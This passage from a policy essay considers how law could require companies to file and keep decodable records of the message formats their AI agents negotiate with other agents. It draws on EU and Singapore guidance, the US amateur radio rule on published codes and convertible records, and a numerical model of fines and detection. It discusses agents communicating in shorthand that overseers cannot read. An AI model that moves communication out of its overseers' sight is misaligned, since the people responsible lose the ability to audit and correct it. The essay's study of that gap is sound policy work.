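In July 2026 the European Commission (2026) published guidelines on a separate part of the Act, the duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI. Under these guidelines, an agent that makes bookings or negotiates contracts must tell the people it deals with that it is artificial and whom it acts for, including when it works with other agents. But the duty excludes "backend machine-to-machine calls" between agents when the outputs aren't meant to reach a person. A related duty to mark AI-generated content also exempts content meant only for communication between machines, according to InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν εκδίδει οδηγίες για τις υποχρεώσεις διαφάνειας της ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek news report.

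These exclusions make sense for rules meant to stop people from being deceived, but they also leave negotiated protocols largely outside Europe's transparency duties. The Commission doesn't mention formats that agents agree on when it explains who must disclose what, and it doesn't mention agents at all in the general part of its draft guidelines on high-risk systems.

Singapore's media and communications regulator, IMDA, has issued guidance specifically for agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. Inside Privacy's *Singapore Issues Governance and Security Guidance for Agentic AI* reports that the framework counts protocols for communication between agents among an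 agent's components. Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* lists whitelists of trusted servers and sandboxes that confine the code an agent runs as the controls for protocols. A whitelist limits which servers an agent may contact but doesn't govern what the agent agrees with them, and neither control depends on keeping a record of the format.

Bucknall and colleagues list work on standards for agents at NIST and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, but such standards would not by themselves oblige an operator to file a format. More guidance on agents may follow in Europe. On 16 November 2026, the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which includes companies and civil society groups, discussed agents as a possible subject for its future advice, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

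### The amateur radio rule

The closest legal precedent comes from amateur radio. Radio amateurs in the United States share their frequencies and can send data as well as speech. Two stations that invented their own digital code would be much like two agents with a private format, able to understand each other while nobody else knew what they were sending. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) addresses this in a short rule, eCFR's *§ 97.309 RTTY and data emission codes*.

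The first half of the rule permits three codes: Baudot, AMTOR and ASCII. With these codes, a station may use "any technique whose technical characteristics have been documented publicly", so long as the purpose is to facilitate communications. The FCC (1995) added this clause after the American Radio Relay League, the amateurs' national association, asked it to remove any doubt that three newer techniques, CLOVER, G-TOR and PacTOR, were legal. The League had worked with the developers of these techniques to document them. The FCC noted in its reasons that the documentation was public and that amateurs could readily buy equipment for the techniques.

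The clause sets up no registry and has no form or deadline, so the FCC has nothing to process. Anyone may invent a technique, but it becomes lawful under this clause only when its characteristics are public, which gives developers a reason to publish them.

The second half of the rule lets stations use codes it doesn't name on certain frequencies, and doesn't require anyone to publish them. Stations must not use such a code "for the purpose of obscuring the meaning of any communication", or send it to a country that has no agreement with the United States permitting the code. If an FCC Regional Director considers it necessary to ensure compliance, the station must stop using the code, restrict its digital transmissions as instructed, and keep "a record, convertible to the original information, of all digital communications transmitted".

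The last of these powers, which lets the Regional Director order a station to keep convertible records, would suit agents particularly well because it concerns whether somebody can recover the meaning, however the parties arrived at the code. A duty to record negotiated protocols would not cover shorthand such as "rain, 11, 12", which the agents never formally agreed on, but a duty to keep convertible records would, since the operator would have to explain what the 12 means. However, a station only starts keeping the record when the Regional Director orders it to, so the order doesn't cover earlier messages. Agent operators would have to keep the means of conversion from the start.

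The ban on obscuring meaning would be less useful. Alice and Bob shortened their messages to save money, and most operators could truthfully give the same reason. If a model wrote the format, an inspector would have trouble showing that anyone had a purpose.

Radio amateurs have also argued over whether published documentation lets a third party read the traffic in practice, usually citing PACTOR. Critics object that stations compress their messages and resend only the packets that the intended receiver missed. A listener who loses a different packet can't ask for it again and may be unable to decompress what follows. Defenders reply that compression isn't encryption and that somebody with suitable equipment can follow the exchange. Both sides have a point, because a particular conversation can be hard to reconstruct even when the method is public.

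Agents could produce the same problem. Suppose a protocol document lets Bob send only the values that have changed since the last forecast. An auditor with the document and Tuesday's reply still couldn't work out Tuesday's forecast without Monday's. A legal duty should therefore require whatever an outsider needs to decode the log, which may include earlier messages or a dictionary that the agents built up.

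The precedent fails in one important respect, which is how violations are detected. Anyone with a receiver can hear an unknown code on the air and complain to the FCC, but agents usually communicate over encrypted connections, so outsiders could rarely overhear an unfiled format and report it.

### What a drafter has to decide

Lawmakers must first decide who files. The company that developed the agent could build filing into its software once for all its customers, but it may never see the formats that their agents negotiate. Platforms, such as cloud companies that run thousands of agents, would be easy to supervise because there are few of them, but they can't read encrypted traffic, and many agents run elsewhere. The deployer, the company that uses the agent, is the best choice for the legal duty because it has the logs and knows what the messages are for. Small companies would neglect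 filing if they had to do it by hand, so the law should also require developers to supply software that files automatically.

Every format that crosses between companies has two deployers. If the law requires one filing but doesn't specify who must make it, each deployer can assume that the other has done it. If both must file, the registry gets everything twice. The simplest solution is to make both responsible and let a single filing satisfy the duty for both.

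A rule also needs to specify what triggers the duty to file. First use is the clearest trigger, but it would cover formats that agents try once and abandon. A minimum number of uses would exclude these, provided that the law counts all exchanges between the two companies rather than uses of a particular hash. If it counted by hash, agents could avoid a threshold of 100 messages by changing a comma in the format after every 99. A trigger based on risk would focus on formats that carry payments, health data or instructions to run code, but the operator would decide whether a format is risky, at least until somebody checks. The usage and risk triggers work better together, with operators filing formats in the risky categories immediately and all others once they reach the threshold.

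The filing deadline depends on whether software also refuses unfiled formats. If it does, agents must file before first use, even if the law gives them longer. If it doesn't, the law can allow a day or a week to file, but it should still require the operator to write the document before first use. Agents can adopt a format, cause an accident and drop the format within an hour, so an operator allowed to write the document later could be describing the format with the accident already in mind.

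The AI Act's ten-year retention period would be long enough for most purposes if it ran from the last use of the format instead of from the day the product went on sale.

Exemptions can weaken a rule like this. Exempting messages within a single organisation would miss some serious risks. CERRE's four hospital systems all work inside one hospital, and a misunderstanding between them could harm a patient. An exemption for small companies would be easy to exploit, because a large company could run its agents through a small subsidiary. The AI Act's simplified form for smaller companies is a better model, since they still have to provide the information. Formats that are already published can safely be exempt from a second filing if the operator records which version its agent uses.

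Pairs of agents in different countries are the most awkward case. Suppose a tour company in Lisbon uses a weather service in Singapore. The AI Act covers foreign providers if people use their system's output in the EU, although the Commission says that incidental or unforeseeable use alone should not trigger the duties. The radio rule is stricter and forbids unnamed codes unless the other country has agreed to them. Such a ban would be disproportionate for weather forecasts. Since each party has the full text of the protocol, the law could require the Lisbon company to file it. The Singapore company might object to a foreign authority receiving details of its service, but the two companies could settle that in their contract before their agents began to negotiate. If Singapore had the same duty, each country could accept a receipt from the other's registry.

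One possible clause, with invented thresholds, would read:

> A company whose agent exchanges structured messages with another company's agent must record whatever an outsider needs to convert those messages into plain language. It must make the record before first use and keep it for ten years after last use. It must file the record within 24 hours if the messages carry payments, health data or instructions to run code. Otherwise, it must file once the two companies have exchanged 100 such messages in a year. A filing by either company counts for both.

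A court would still have to decide what "structured" means. Many messages fall between "Rain, 11, 12", which probably qualifies, and a polite sentence about the weather, which doesn't.

### When would an operator comply?

Many companies would obey such a law because it was the law. A company that looked only at the money would file if

*c* < *b* + *qF*.

Here *c* is the cost of filing, including any secrets the company gives away, and *b* is the company's own benefit from having filed. The chance that an authority detects a failure to file is *q*, and the penalty is *F*, so the expected penalty for not filing is *qF*.

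Suppose that filing costs a data company €5,000 a year, mostly because it would rather not show a regulator what it sells, and that the record would save it €1,000 a year in arguments with customers. The risk of a fine has to make up the other €4,000. Suppose also that the authority inspects 2 per cent of companies a year and that an inspector has a 5 per cent chance of noticing an unfiled format in a company's traffic. The chance of detection is then 0.1 per cent a year (0.02 × 0.05).

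| Fine | Chance of detection in a year | Expected penalty | Benefit plus expected penalty | Does the company file? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €1,000,000 | 0.1% | €1,000 | €2,000 | No |
| €3,000,000 | 0.1% | €3,000 | €4,000 | No |
| €100,000 | 5% | €5,000 | €6,000 | Yes |

If the chance of detection is 0.1 per cent, a fine of €1 million isn't enough to make the company file, and neither is a fine of €3 million. If the chance is 5 per cent, a fine of €100,000 is enough. A fine of €5 million would also work at 0.1 per cent if the company could pay it. But a company that owns only €2 million can't lose more than that, so its expected penalty is at most €2,000 and it still wouldn't file. Authorities and courts are also reluctant to impose very large fines for a missing document.

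If the authority inspected 10 per cent of companies a year instead of 2, the chance of detection would rise to 0.5 per cent. The expected penalty from a €1 million fine would then be €5,000, and the company would file. But the authority would need about five times as many inspectors. The inspector's 5 per cent chance of finding the format is harder to raise. It depends on how much traffic the company logs, because an inspector can't find a format in traffic that was never logged. The AI Act's rules for the most capable models have a similar problem. Uuk reports that three campaign groups wrote to EU leaders in November 2026, complaining that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations and asking the EU to build the capacity to check them.

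An inspection of one company can also expose its partners. If two companies share an unfiled format, an inspector might find it at either, which roughly doubles the chance of discovery to 0.2 per cent. If a company uses the same format with 40 customers, an inspector could find it at any of 41 companies, and the chance rises to about 4 per cent (1 − 0.999^41). The expected penalty from a €1 million fine is then about €40,000, so the company files. Deterrence therefore works well for popular formats, which would probably survive without a law because so many companies have copies, but badly for formats that only two companies share, which are the kind an investigator is most likely to find missing.

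A regulator could close some of this gap through investigations of serious incidents, since investigators will look for the protocol document and notice if it is missing. If the data company has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of an incident that leads to such a search, its chance of detection rises from 0.1 to about 0.6 per cent. The expected cost of the €1 million fine is then €6,000, which is more than the cost of filing. This works only if the company can't backdate the document, so the law should accept only records with a receipt from before the incident.

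Regulators can also raise *b*, the company's own benefit from filing. If a customer worth €5,000 a year refuses unfiled formats, which software could do automatically, the company loses that money even if no inspector visits. In the example, the prospect of losing that one customer would give the company more reason to file than the €3 million fine.
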